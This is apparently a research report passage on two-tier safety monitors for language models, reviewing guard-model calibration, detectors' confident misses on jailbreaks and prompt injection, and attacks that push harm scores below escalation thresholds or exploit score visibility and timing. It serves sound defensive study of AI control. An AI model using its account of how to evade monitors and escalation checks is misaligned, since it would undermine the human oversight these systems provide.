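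An attacker can try to fool a learned escalation rule, because the rule is itself a model. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) finds that manipulated inputs can send decisions to a less reliable judge or overload a particular one. *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) reports that attackers can make the learned decision modules in language-model cascades stop early or escalate needlessly. In systems that choose which model answers a question, attacks can raise costs, worsen answers or send questions to a model with weaker safeguards (*RerouteGuard*, 2026).

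A learned rule can route requests unsafely even when nobody is attacking the rule itself. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes tests of routing systems trained on people's preferences between models' answers. Some of these systems sent jailbreak attempts to weaker, less safe models, apparently because they routed requests by general category.

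None of these studies tested attacks on a probe that predicts delegation value. Pona and colleagues used only fixed datasets with no adversarial inputs, and they acknowledge that probes are vulnerable to attacks that disguise a model's activations. To get past their monitor, a harmful message would need both a low harm score and a low predicted delegation value. This is harder than getting a low harm score alone, but perhaps not much harder, because both probes use activations from the same layer of the same model, and a disguise that changes those activations could fool both. The second probe was also trained on the first probe's mistakes on about 1,400 ordinary examples, so there is little reason to expect it to predict mistakes caused by a new kind of disguise. Testing this would require adaptive attacks on the whole system and a count of how often both probes fail together.

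The budget guarantee depends on the same assumption about future inputs as other certificates, so someone who sends many messages that trigger needless escalation can push the escalation rate above the certified limit. This only costs money if the operator lets the rate rise, but if the operator enforces the budget as a hard cap, those messages can use up the checks needed for harmful ones.

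## How confident safety classifiers are on disguised harmful prompts

A guard model's confidence might be more useful than that of the general-purpose models tested on exam questions. Some guards are fairly well calibrated on plainly worded requests. However, they miss many more harmful requests when those requests are disguised, and the few available measurements suggest that their confidence in these wrong classifications is usually close to 100%.

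### From two token scores to a confidence

Before a guard model writes its verdict, it computes a score (logit) for every token it could write next. The normalized harm score described earlier uses only the scores for "unsafe" and "safe", $z_u$ and $z_s$:

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u}+e^{z_s}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_u-z_s)}}.$$

The harm score depends only on the difference between the two scores. If "unsafe" leads by 3, the harm score is about 95%, and if it leads by 5, the harm score is 99.3%. If "safe" leads by 3, the harm score is about 5%, which is too low to trigger escalation at a threshold of 0.10. That threshold corresponds to a lead of about 2.2 for "safe".

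A guard model can give "safe" a high probability before it has seen any content. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested guard models on a blank message. WildGuard, an open model with 7 billion parameters, called it safe with 99.5% confidence, a log-odds lead of 5.3. A harmful prompt has to supply enough evidence to overcome that lead. Sometimes one word is enough. Replacing the blank with "unsafe" cut the original Llama Guard's probability of "safe" from 75.5% to 18.2%.

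### Calibration on known jailbreaks

The same study was the first broad measurement of guard-model calibration, covering nine models and twelve benchmarks. All nine models can judge replies, and six can also judge prompts. On seven ordinary prompt sets, average ECE ranged from 0.144 for WildGuard to 0.285 for Llama Guard. Several models, including WildGuard, Llama Guard and Llama Guard 3, gave most of their verdicts with 90 to 100% confidence. Two Aegis guards and MD-Judge were not generally overconfident.

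Liu and colleagues then tested the classifiers on 602 jailbreak prompts from HarmBench and the replies to them. The prompts came from published attack methods, so the test was static. The table compares the ECEs on this set with those on 239 undisguised harmful requests, also from HarmBench.

| Guard model | Undisguised requests | Jailbreak prompts | Replies to jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
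| Llama Guard | 0.681 | 0.693 | 0.308 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.303 | 0.596 | 0.244 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.088 | 0.462 | 0.208 |
| Aegis Guard Defensive | 0.505 | 0.404 | 0.215 |
| Aegis Guard Permissive | 0.594 | 0.544 | 0.121 |
| WildGuard | 0.063 | 0.349 | 0.131 |

Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard would pass for well calibrated on the undisguised requests, but their ECE was more than five times as high on jailbreaks. The Aegis guards did badly on both. (The undisguised requests include copyright violations, which some guards' policies may not cover.)

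All six guards were better calibrated on replies than on jailbreak prompts, with an average ECE of 0.205 against 0.508. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because a jailbreak makes the prompt more unusual than the reply. The gap is a reason to check replies too, but it doesn't make them a safe fallback. WildGuard's ECE on replies ranged from 0.092 to 0.373 depending on which chatbot had written them, in samples of only 33 to 69 replies each. In *TRACE* (2026), the guard PolyGuard-8B missed only 9.6% of unsafe prompts overall, but its F1 score on final replies fell to 29.9, apparently when the attacker had encoded the request.

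### Was WildGuard overconfident or underconfident?

WildGuard had the best F1 score on the jailbreak prompts, 92.8, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.349. Liu and colleagues treat this as a warning about reliability. For a cascade, it matters whether the classifier was overconfident or underconfident, and ECE doesn't distinguish the two.

Suppose two guards each judge 100 harmful prompts. Guard A is 100% confident every time and gets 85 right. Guard B is 85% confident every time and gets all 100 right. Both have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.15. If the system escalates prompts when a guard's uncertainty (1 minus its confidence) exceeds 0.10, Guard A's 15 misses never reach the second tier. Guard B's underconfidence sends every prompt there, which at worst wastes some computing time.

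WildGuard's F1 score points towards underconfidence. An F1 of 92.8 means that errors can make up at most 13.4% of all verdicts:

$$\text{F1} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + \text{errors}} = 0.928 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{errors} = 0.155\,TP \;\Rightarrow\; \text{error rate} \le \frac{0.155}{1.155} = 0.134,$$

where $TP$ is the number of harmful prompts the guard caught. Overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the error rate, since even total confidence exceeds accuracy only by the share of wrong answers. So at least 0.215 of the 0.349 would have to come from right verdicts with too little confidence.

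But the rest of the evidence suggests that WildGuard is overconfident. Its reliability diagram (a plot of accuracy against confidence) shows this on an ordinary test set. For the jailbreak prompts, Liu and colleagues give neither a diagram nor the balance of safe and unsafe labels, but they report how several corrections changed the ECE, and two of these results are informative.

WildGuard was probably not mostly underconfident on jailbreaks. Temperature scaling almost certainly lowered its confidence, because the scaling raised ECE on two sets of plainly harmful prompts that WildGuard nearly always got right. If WildGuard had been mostly underconfident on jailbreaks, lowering its confidence should have raised ECE there too, but ECE fell slightly, to 0.343.

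The other correction, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by the probability the guard gives that label on a blank message. For WildGuard, this multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199, so any "unsafe" verdict ends up with at least 99.5% confidence. If all the jailbreak prompts were harmful, as their origin suggests, this would have removed nearly all the underconfidence and left an ECE of at most about 0.14, but the reported ECE is 0.262.

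The F1 score and the ECE therefore probably don't come from the same verdicts. One of them may be a mistake, or they may be based on different labels. If WildGuard missed about a third of the prompts while nearly certain they were safe, that would explain the ECE and how both corrections changed it, but its F1 would then be about 79. Overconfidence is the more likely explanation, and the one that would harm a cascade.

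There is less doubt about the original Llama Guard. With two labels, confidence is never below 0.5, so underconfidence can't exceed 0.5 in any group of verdicts. Its ECE of 0.693 therefore means that at least 39% of its verdicts were wrong.

### How many disguised requests guards miss

More recent work mostly measures how often classifiers detect harmful prompts before and after disguise. In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) applied ten published jailbreak methods to 1,879 unsafe prompts. Detection rates fell from 81.6% to 57.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 76.6% to 39.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. For the three methods that encode or translate the request, Llama Guard 3's detection rate ranged from 2.6% to 32.7%.

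Training on such attacks helps a great deal. After Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on 940 of the jailbreak prompts, it detected about 92% of the test prompts. But the test prompts used the same ten methods as the training prompts, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would detect other disguises. The same caution applies to *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a guard with only 0.6 billion parameters designed to withstand disguised text. Its F1 score on harmful messages was 94.6 before disguise and 85.2 after.

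Like the probe that Kramár and colleagues tested, guards can do much worse on newly written prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), guards detected 91% of harmful prompts from a public benchmark but 24% of newly written ones that placed the request in a plausible professional setting. Some guards may have been trained on the public prompts, which would widen the gap. Harmless text around a harmful request can also lower detection. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), adding ordinary Wikipedia articles to the guards' input pushed verdicts towards "safe", which reduced false alarms on harmless questions but made the guards miss some harmful ones.

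### The figure a cascade designer needs

A detection rate counts every harm score below 0.5 as a miss. A cascade can still recover a miss if the score is above its escalation threshold $\tau$, so its designer needs the rate of confident misses:

$$P(s<\tau \mid \text{harmful}) = P(s<0.5 \mid \text{harmful}) \times P(s<\tau \mid \text{harmful},\, s<0.5),$$

where $s$ is the harm score. The first factor is the ordinary miss rate. The second is the share of missed harmful prompts that the guard scores as benign too confidently for the system to escalate them.

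Llama Guard 3 missed 42.5% of Yang and colleagues' jailbreak prompts, or 425 in every 1,000. If 90% of those misses scored below 0.10, about 383 would never reach the second tier. If only 20% did, 85 would never reach it. Both cases fit the published detection rate, and Yang and colleagues give no confidence figures that would narrow the range. Expected calibration error (ECE) wouldn't narrow it either, because harmful messages are rare and hardly affect ECE.

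### Prompt-injection detectors miss with near-certainty

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) comes closest to measuring the rate of confident misses. Biswas tested three released detectors of prompt injection, an instruction planted in text that a model will read, such as an email or a web page. He also tested a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, using the normalized probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its score. For each detector, Biswas chose the threshold that 1% of harmless standalone prompts exceeded and kept it for all other tests. The table shows the share of attacks that scored below that threshold.

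| Attack | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection sent as a standalone prompt | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% | 31.2% |
| Scam or misinformation text planted in a document | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% | 46.7% |
| Instruction in a document that changes the model's task | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% | 80.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% | 8.1% |

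The thresholds for the three dedicated detectors were 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021. A cascade that escalated scores above 0.10 would therefore miss at least as many attacks as the table shows. The attacks that Qwen2.5-7B missed scored so close to zero on average that nearly all of them would stay below 0.10 too.

Biswas emphasizes the average confidence of the misses, which was at least 99% wherever there were enough misses to calculate it. The low thresholds partly guarantee this. For example, a miss that scores below a threshold of 0.004 must have more than 99.6% confidence in "benign". But the dedicated detectors gave the missed attacks average harm scores of roughly 0.001 to 0.007, so the scores were not bunched just under the threshold. For a cascade, the miss rate at a stated threshold is more useful than the average confidence of the misses.

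The smaller Prompt-Guard-2 detector missed 90% of the planted scams and misinformation and the larger one missed 22%, but their confidence when they missed was almost the same.

The larger Prompt-Guard-2 is also an example of how a low overall ECE can hide severe miscalibration on rare attacks. Its ECE was 0.062 on a test of 60 planted scam and misinformation texts and 778 harmless documents, but 0.907 on the 60 attacks alone. The attacks made up only 7% of the test, so their error could add only about 0.065 (7% of 0.907) to the overall ECE.

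The detectors missed effective attacks as well as weak ones. When Biswas ran the planted instructions on two small chat models, about two in five worked, and those the detectors had missed worked about as often as those they had caught.

These classifiers are small and have a narrower task than guard models, and Biswas took all the planted instructions from one benchmark. The classifiers also did well on known jailbreaks, the main thing their developers built them to catch. The results show how confident a detector can be about an attack it doesn't recognize, but the percentages don't apply to Llama Guard or WildGuard.

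### A confident miss can still rank above harmless messages

Biswas concludes that escalating low-confidence verdicts can't recover these misses, because the detectors make them with high confidence. This is convincing for the three dedicated detectors on instructions that change the model's task. Their AUROCs for separating those attacks from harmless documents were between 0.42 and 0.63, so no threshold would work well. Even with thresholds reset on the harmless documents to give a 1% false positive rate, the detectors missed at least 96% of the attacks.

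The conclusion is too strong for Qwen2.5-7B. With a fixed threshold, it missed 80.5% of the same attacks. But it gave most harmless documents even lower harm scores than the attacks, so its AUROC was 0.909. An operator who escalated the highest-scoring tenth of documents could catch many of the attacks that the threshold missed.

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many attacks at its chosen threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) studied jailbreak detectors that read a model's internals and found this problem with several families of attack. It also found that thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate on curated harmless prompts gave different rates on real users' messages. A cascade with such a threshold would escalate more or less traffic than its operator had planned.

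### Why there is so little middle ground

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) studied how guards reach their confidence. They revealed prompts from left to right, a tenth at a time, and recorded the harm score at each step. With most existing guards, the score often jumped from near zero to near certainty when a short, suspicious phrase appeared. In one example, moving the words "credit card details" within the prompt could reverse a guard's verdict.

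If a guard reacts mainly to such telltale phrases, few messages will get a middling score, so a cascade that escalates uncertain cases will escalate few of them. A harmful request without one of these phrases may still score near "safe". This is an inference from ordinary test prompts, since Lek and colleagues didn't run the experiment on jailbreaks.

Their calibration results also show how ECE can hide very confident errors. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard had almost the same average ECE (0.127 and 0.126), but their negative log-likelihoods were 1.69 and 0.50. This measure gives each verdict a penalty of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the guard gave to the correct label. The penalty is 0.7 when $p$ is 50%, 4.6 at 1% and 9.2 at 0.01%. Llama Guard 4 must have made many more errors with extreme confidence, or been more confident when it was wrong, though its negative log-likelihood doesn't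 separate misses from false alarms.

### Reading the scores differently

Some newer detectors don't rely on the scores of two verdict tokens. Lek and colleagues built one that hides parts of a message and measures how well a model can reconstruct them, once assuming the message is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. The difference between the two log-likelihoods replaces $z_u-z_s$ in the formula above. Their detector's average ECE of 0.0875 was the lowest of 13 guards, but only slightly lower than the 0.0951 of Llama Guard 3, the best existing guard. Its score also rose more gradually as the prompt appeared.

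Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, ask a model to grade a prompt from 0 to 9 and take the average of the digits, weighted by their probabilities. They do this once for how malicious the prompt is and once for how benign, then combine the two:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,s_{\text{malicious}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(9 - s_{\text{benign}}).$$

A prompt graded 6 for malice and 2 for benignness scores 6.5. Zhang and colleagues report strong detection with few false alarms. Grading with ten digits leaves more room for intermediate scores than choosing between two labels, but a disguised prompt gets an intermediate score only if the model detects something suspicious in it.

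A third design predicts what the protected model will do instead of judging the prompt's wording. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the probabilities of the words the model might write in its first few steps to train a guard that predicts how often the reply would be unsafe. The training target comes from 16 sampled continuations per example. The guard's ECE was 72% lower on average than that of the best existing method. The comparison favours this guard because, unlike the others, it was trained to predict the quantity used for scoring. In a more practical test, stopping replies after ten steps kept the success rate of six published jailbreak methods to 1% or less.

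### Which studies report confident misses

| Study | What it reports | What a cascade designer still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Biswas | Miss rates at stated low thresholds, and confidence on the misses | The same figures for guard models |
| Liu and colleagues | ECE and F1, on ordinary prompts and jailbreaks | The share of misses above any confidence level |
| Lek and colleagues | ECE, and the share of all verdicts that are wrong with over 90% confidence | Misses counted separately from false alarms, and a dedicated jailbreak test |
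| Huang and colleagues | ECE, a similar calibration measure, and the success rate of attacks | Confidence on the prompts their guard misses |
| Yang and colleagues | Detection rates before and after disguise | Any measure of confidence |

Liu et al. and Lek et al. had already calculated a harm score for each prompt, so they could have produced the missing figure just by counting the harmful prompts that scored below a few possible thresholds. An operator can make the same count on labelled examples, separately for each kind of disguise.

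## Whether attackers can produce a confident benign verdict

Counting confident misses on labelled examples covers only the disguises someone has already collected, and an attacker can develop new ones against the monitor. If the monitor chooses between two labels, a disguise that lowers the harm score far enough produces a confident benign verdict by definition. If the monitor writes its confidence as a separate number, an attacker may have to influence both the verdict and the number, and the main published attacks on that number lower it rather than raise it. The clearest evidence that attackers can raise confidence in wrong answers comes from models that read images.

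### With two labels, verdict and confidence are one number

A two-label monitor's harm score determines both its verdict and its confidence, so an attacker can get a confident benign verdict by lowering the score far enough, without a separate method for raising the confidence.

A cascade does make the attacker lower the score further. Suppose an undisguised request scores 0.95, which is a log-odds of 2.9.

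| What the attacker has to get past | Score must fall below | Required fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| The first tier working alone | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| An escalation threshold of 0.10 | 0.10 | 5.1 |
| An escalation threshold of 0.01 | 0.01 | 7.5 |
| An escalation threshold of 0.001 | 0.001 | 9.9 |

Each tenfold cut in the threshold adds about 2.3 to 2.4 to the distance, but it also means the operator escalates more harmless messages. Whether the extra distance matters depends on how far disguises move the score. The prompt-injection detectors that Biswas tested gave the attacks they missed average scores below 0.01, even though nobody had developed those attacks against these detectors.

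An attack can also defeat a cascade without changing the first tier's verdict. A disguised message that scores 0.30 already counts as benign, but a cascade with a threshold of 0.10 would escalate it. If the attacker lowers the score to 0.05, the verdict stays the same but the message skips the second check. An operator who tracks only the first tier's accuracy would see no difference.

Galil and El-Yaniv showed in 2021 that small changes to an image could distort a classifier's confidence without changing its predicted label. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) extended the method to raise or lower confidence at will. Raising a standard classifier's confidence in all its predictions increased its calibration error from 3.7% to 23.7%. When they did the same to a classifier trained to resist ordinary attacks, its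 calibration error fell from 9.0% to 0.9%, presumably because it had been underconfident. An operator tracking calibration error to detect attacks would have mistaken this one for an improvement.

### Attacks on stated confidence mostly lower it

When a general language model replies "safe, 95%", the verdict and the stated confidence are separate outputs, and one can change without the other. An attacker could in principle make the model give the wrong verdict while it still expresses doubt.

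In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) ran the first broad study of attacks on stated confidence. They mainly tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, with smaller checks on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. The questions came from TruthfulQA, medical entrance exams (MedMCQA) and general-knowledge puzzles with true-or-false answers (StrategyQA). They obtained each model's stated confidence in four ways: directly, after reasoning, step by step, or as an average over several samples. Some attacks made small edits to the text that roughly preserved its meaning, and others used a fixed phrase that worked across many prompts.

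In the most extreme case, the attacks on questions cut average stated confidence by 30 percentage points. The most effective of the main editing methods lowered confidence on about four questions in ten, by around 18 points each, so the average over all questions fell by much less. Attacks on the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) could lower confidence further. In one test, they cut Llama-3-8B's average from 92% to 52%.

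Many answers also changed, including all the originally correct ones in some tests. Some of this was due to general sensitivity to added text. Random words, added as a control, changed 45% of Llama-3-8B's correct answers, compared with 56% for the phrases developed to lower confidence. But the random words hardly changed average confidence, while the developed phrases lowered it by about 10 points on Llama-3-8B and by less than 2 on GPT-3.5.

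Most of the defences tested didn't help. Filters let through most attacked prompts, and rewording prompts before they reached the model left much of the attacks' effect in place. Rewording also affected unattacked prompts. On StrategyQA, it raised Llama-3-8B's average confidence by 25 points when the model gave its confidence directly.

For a cascade, however, these attacks mostly move confidence in a harmless direction. Suppose the system escalates every verdict below 80% confidence. An attack that lowers confidence in a benign verdict from 90% to 70% sends the message to the stronger model, which someone hiding a harmful request wants to avoid. Such attacks could waste money or use up the stronger model's capacity, but they don't show that anyone can make a monitor more confident in a wrong benign verdict.

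Obadinma and Zhu say that attacks can also raise a model's confidence, but have less room to do so because the models are already very confident. That high starting confidence is itself a problem for a cascade. GPT-3.5 stated an average confidence of about 94 to 96% when asked directly, which would clear most thresholds even if an attacker did nothing to raise it.

### A wrong verdict may bring high confidence with it

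An attacker who tries only to change the verdict may therefore get a confident verdict without aiming for one. Obadinma and Zhu ran one test close to this situation. They had two models label film reviews as positive or negative after other researchers had altered the reviews to cause mistakes. When GPT-3.5 stated its confidence directly, its accuracy fell from 100% on the original reviews to 86.3% on the altered ones, but its average confidence fell only from 92.7% to 90.4%. Across both models and all four ways of asking, average confidence never fell by more than 5 points.

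The averages don't settle the matter, because they mix right and wrong verdicts. If the whole 2.3-point fall came from the 13.7% of reviews that GPT-3.5 now got wrong, its confidence in those fell by about

$$2.3 / 0.137 \approx 17 \text{ points}.$$

With the other three ways of asking, the same calculation gives 27 to 34 points, which could be enough to trigger escalation. A cascade designer would want to know the confidence on the newly wrong verdicts alone, but the study doesn't report it.

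Other evidence suggests that confidence in the wrong verdicts stayed high. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) examined which parts of a model produce its stated confidence. Replacing the model's answer with a plausible wrong one affected that confidence in much the same way as replacing it with the correct one. The paper concludes that stated confidence depends on the answer the model has committed to, and very little on whether that answer is right. If monitors work the same way, a model that has settled on "safe" will usually state high confidence in that verdict.

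Karmakar and Chatterjee found the same pattern with no attacker involved. On MMLU-Pro, the models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token-probability confidence. In the worst cases, the model's probabilities were spread over several answers, but it still stated high confidence. The probabilities contained signs of doubt that the stated confidence left out, so an operator with access to them has a good reason to use them instead.

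Stated confidence also depends only weakly on what the question contains. When Obadinma and Zhu deleted words from the questions one after another, average confidence stayed within 15% of its starting value even with most of the text gone, while the answers changed more and more often. A monitor may therefore still give a confident verdict on a message it can't understand, though nobody ran this test on monitors.

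There is also some direct evidence that a prompt can raise a model's stated confidence. When the prompt asked a model to be more or less confident, its stated confidence often moved in the requested direction. In one test, GPT-3.5's average rose from about 69% to 97%, and some of its answers changed as well. Requests in the system prompt had less effect. The study doesn't show whether a user could raise a monitor's confidence this way. Its models were answering exam questions addressed to them, whereas a monitor receives the user's message as material to judge and so might be less likely to follow requests in it.

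### Raising confidence in wrong answers

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) report the strongest result, in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*. They tested four models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on three sets of questions about images. Their attacks made small changes to the image and had to leave the model's answer identical, character for character. The attacks lowered the model's confidence in right answers and raised its confidence in wrong ones.

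The attack targeted seven confidence signals, including token probability and several kinds of probe. On unaltered images, the typical AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and question set. Under attack, the typical AUROC was 0.09 or less for every model and question set, so the signals almost always gave wrong answers higher confidence than right ones. Of the 84 combinations of signal, model and question set, 83 fell below chance.

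Those figures assume an attacker who knows which answers are right. A weaker attacker, who had to guess this from the model's own confidence, still pushed both signals it was tested on below chance in every setting, but by a smaller margin. The first attacker is closer to what a safety monitor would face, because someone sending a harmful message knows it is harmful.

AUROC combines the effects of raising and lowering confidence, but only raising it produces confident misses. A simulated gate separated the two effects by accepting answers whose confidence was above a threshold and holding back the rest. On unaltered images, it let through 10% of wrong answers. In the worst case, the attack made the gate accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. If it also still accepted the original 10%, it let through about 86% of all wrong answers. When the attack targeted the gate directly,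 the accepted answers were less accurate than the full set of answers for all twelve pairs of model and question set, so having no gate would have been better.

Hardening the probes against attack didn't solve the problem. For Gemma-3-12B on one question set, a lightly hardened probe had an AUROC of 0.865 on unaltered images and 0.061 under attack. The most hardened version reached 0.385 under attack, still worse than guessing, and its AUROC on unaltered images fell to 0.629. Hardening made the probes less vulnerable by removing their reliance on much of the information that had made them useful. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained only the probes, so a defence that retrains the whole model might do better.

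In one setting, where the answers were long and all different, two kinds of probe still performed above chance on two of the four models, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.62. The researchers couldn't explain why those two models differed from the others.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to text monitors. An attacker can make thousands of tiny changes to an image that hardly alter its content, but text changes a word or a character at a time, and each change can alter the meaning. The attacker also had full access to the model that answered the questions, which users of a hosted chatbot don't have. On the other hand, a monitoring probe reads the same kind of activations as the probes that failed here, and someone attacking a monitor doesn't need to keep an answer exactly the same.

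### Guarantees for confidence under attack

A guarantee would rule such attacks out for some defined set of changes. For a two-label monitor, suppose no permitted change can move the harm score by more than $\Delta$. Then a message that would score $s$ without the disguise can't score below $s-\Delta$ with it. An operator who wants to escalate every message with an undisguised score of at least 0.5 has to set the threshold at

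$$\tau \le 0.5 - \Delta.$$

If $\Delta = 0.3$, the threshold is 0.2, which may be practical. If $\Delta$ is 0.5 or more, the only safe choice is to escalate everything.

For image classifiers, methods for calculating such ranges exist. Emde and colleagues use them to find the worst calibration an attacker could cause. Say the confidence on image $i$ can't leave the range from $l_i$ to $u_i$, and no permitted change alters the predicted label. The attacker does most damage by pushing right predictions down to $l_i$ and wrong ones up to $u_i$. Measured by the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), the worst case is

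$$\frac{1}{N}\Bigl[\sum_{\text{right}} (1-l_i)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_i^2\Bigr].$$

A wrong prediction at 60% confidence normally adds 0.36 to the sum. If an attacker can raise it to 90%, it adds 0.81.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is harder to bound because a small change can move a prediction into a different confidence group, so a numerical search is used to estimate the worst case. On a standard set of small images, the estimated worst-case ECE rose from 10.9% for the smallest permitted changes to 56.4% for changes 20 times as large. Special training reduced the second figure to 47.1%, which is still far too high to base a threshold on.

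More recent work has made the calculation cheaper. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, bound the calibration gap within each confidence group of a medical image classifier:

$$\text{gap under attack} \le \text{observed gap} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m}} + L R,$$

where $m$ is the number of examples in the group, $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of error (5%), $R$ is the size of the largest permitted change, and $L$ is the steepest rate at which confidence changes with the image. Take an observed gap of 0.05 from 100 examples, a steepness of 1 and an $R$ of 0.1. The bound is $0.05 + 0.14 + 0.10 = 0.29$, so answers given at 95% confidence could be right only 66% of the time.

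The method estimates $L$ from the slope at each image instead of proving a maximum, so the bound is approximate. In tests with vision transformers (a common type of image model), the bound held for 90 to 99% of confidence groups on familiar data, and for fewer when the data changed. For the two smaller models, it differed from the true gap by 0.3 to 0.5 on average.

Neither method deals with text, where a disguise can rewrite the whole message and no small $R$ describes the change. Both also limit only average calibration error, which poorly predicts how many of the rare harmful messages a monitor misses. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that a cascade of image classifiers may not be robust even when each classifier's own robustness guarantee is valid. Sun and colleagues found that attackers can make language-model cascades both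 less accurate and more expensive to run.

### What the attacker's success depends on

Without a guarantee, the operator has to judge how hard the attack would be in practice. That depends mostly on what the attacker knows about the first tier, what feedback they get, how many times they can try, and whether the disguised request still gets a useful answer.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured the effect of the attacker's knowledge and feedback. A separately trained model judged whether each answer was right, and the attacker was given increasing access to that model. The table shows averages over twelve pairings of an answering model with a judging model.

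| Attacker's access to the judging model | Its AUROC, right against wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 |
| None (the attack targets only the answering model) | 0.571 |
| Sees whether it accepts or rejects | 0.601 |
| Sees its score | 0.480 |
| Full access to its internals | 0.287 |

Seeing accept-or-reject decisions gave the attacker no clear advantage over having no access, at least on this measure and with a limited number of queries. When the attacker could see the score, the judge did worse than chance. An operator can therefore make attacks harder by keeping the first tier's score private. Accept-or-reject feedback was still enough to flip the judge's decision on about half of the items. The decisions that attackers couldn't flip had mostly started much further from the judge's threshold, so distance from the threshold seems to give some protection here too, as in the log-odds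 example.

Full access is realistic for a public guard model, because anyone can download one and practise attacks on it in private. If an operator uses one unmodified as the first tier, attackers who can tell which model it is get unlimited tries and its exact scores. A private probe is harder to study, though attackers could still learn from its behaviour. Sun and colleagues include delay and cost among the things an outsider can observe. In a cascade that holds messages for a second check, a pause could reveal an escalation even if the operator hides every score.

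The number of tries depends partly on what the operator does about failed ones. Suppose 30% of an attacker's attempts score below the escalation threshold, and 20% of those get a useful answer. The chance of success per attempt is then

$$p = 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06.$$

Suppose also that the second tier catches all of the other 70%, and the operator closes the account after $k$ catches. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success before the account closes is

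$$1 - \left(\frac{0.70}{0.06+0.70}\right)^{k}.$$

That comes to about 8% for $k=1$, 22% for $k=3$ and 56% for $k=10$. An attacker who learns from each failure would do better, and one who can open new accounts effectively has a larger $k$. Closing accounts quickly also punishes legitimate users whose messages the second tier wrongly flags.

The 20% in this example is the part that studies of confidence most often leave out. A disguise that fools the monitor doesn't help the attacker if the main model can't understand the request, refuses it or answers something else. Obadinma and Zhu required their edited text to score at least 80% on an automatic measure of how closely its meaning matched the original, but a request can pass such a test and still lose a detail the attacker needs.

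The gap in ability between the two models probably helps the attacker. A large chatbot may understand a disguised request that a small guard model can't, so the guard misses it and the chatbot can still answer. A probe on the chatbot's own activations has less of this problem, because a model that understands the request well enough to answer it must represent its meaning somewhere, although the probe may still fail to detect that meaning.

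### What this leaves open for small text monitors

The evidence for small language-model monitors is uneven.

| Claim | Status for small text monitors |
|---|---|
| A harm score below the escalation threshold makes a harmful message a confident miss | True by definition for two-label monitors |
| Existing disguises can push scores that low | Shown for prompt-injection detectors, likely for some guard models |
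| Attackers can lower stated confidence | Shown on exam questions, not on monitors |
| Attackers can raise stated confidence in a wrong benign verdict | Untested; requests in the prompt raised it on exam questions |
| Attackers can raise a probe's or a token probability's confidence in a wrong answer | Shown for models that read images, inferred for text |
| An attacker with only accept-or-refuse feedback can do this and still get a useful answer | Not tested in any of these studies |

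I think the inference that attackers can produce a confident benign verdict is strong for a two-label monitor, because the attacker only needs a low score, and ordinary disguises already produce low scores in some detectors. The inference is weaker for stated confidence, but monitors state high confidence so often that an attacker may never need to raise it.

An experiment could settle most of this. People would try to disguise harmful requests from a small text monitor, some with access to its scores and some without. For each attempt, researchers would record the harm score, the monitor's stated confidence if it gives one, and whether the main model's answer was useful. They could then report how many tries it took to get a useful answer at each escalation threshold. Red-teaming of deployed cascades, in which companies pay people to attack the whole system, comes closest to this, but those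 tests usually record only whether an attack got through.

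## What two-tier monitors achieve in tests and in deployment

All seven two-tier monitors in the table below use a trained classifier as the first tier, and none uses stated confidence to decide what to escalate. Most escalate based on a score for harm or high stakes. The monitors in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) instead escalate every message on a sensitive topic, however innocent it looks.

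| Monitor | First tier | What triggers escalation | Who or what tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes cascade, 2025 | Probe | A score near the median | Ordinary conversations |
| Anthropic's cheap monitors, 2025 | Probe, small model or one retrained layer | A harm score above a low threshold | Disguised questions and recorded attacks on other models |
| Anthropic's first production-style cascade, 2026 | Small language model | A harm score above a low threshold | Paid attackers |
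| Anthropic's final system, 2026 | Probe | A harm score above a threshold | Paid attackers |
| Google's Gemini cascade, 2026 | Probe | A harm score between two thresholds | Known jailbreaks and newly written prompts |
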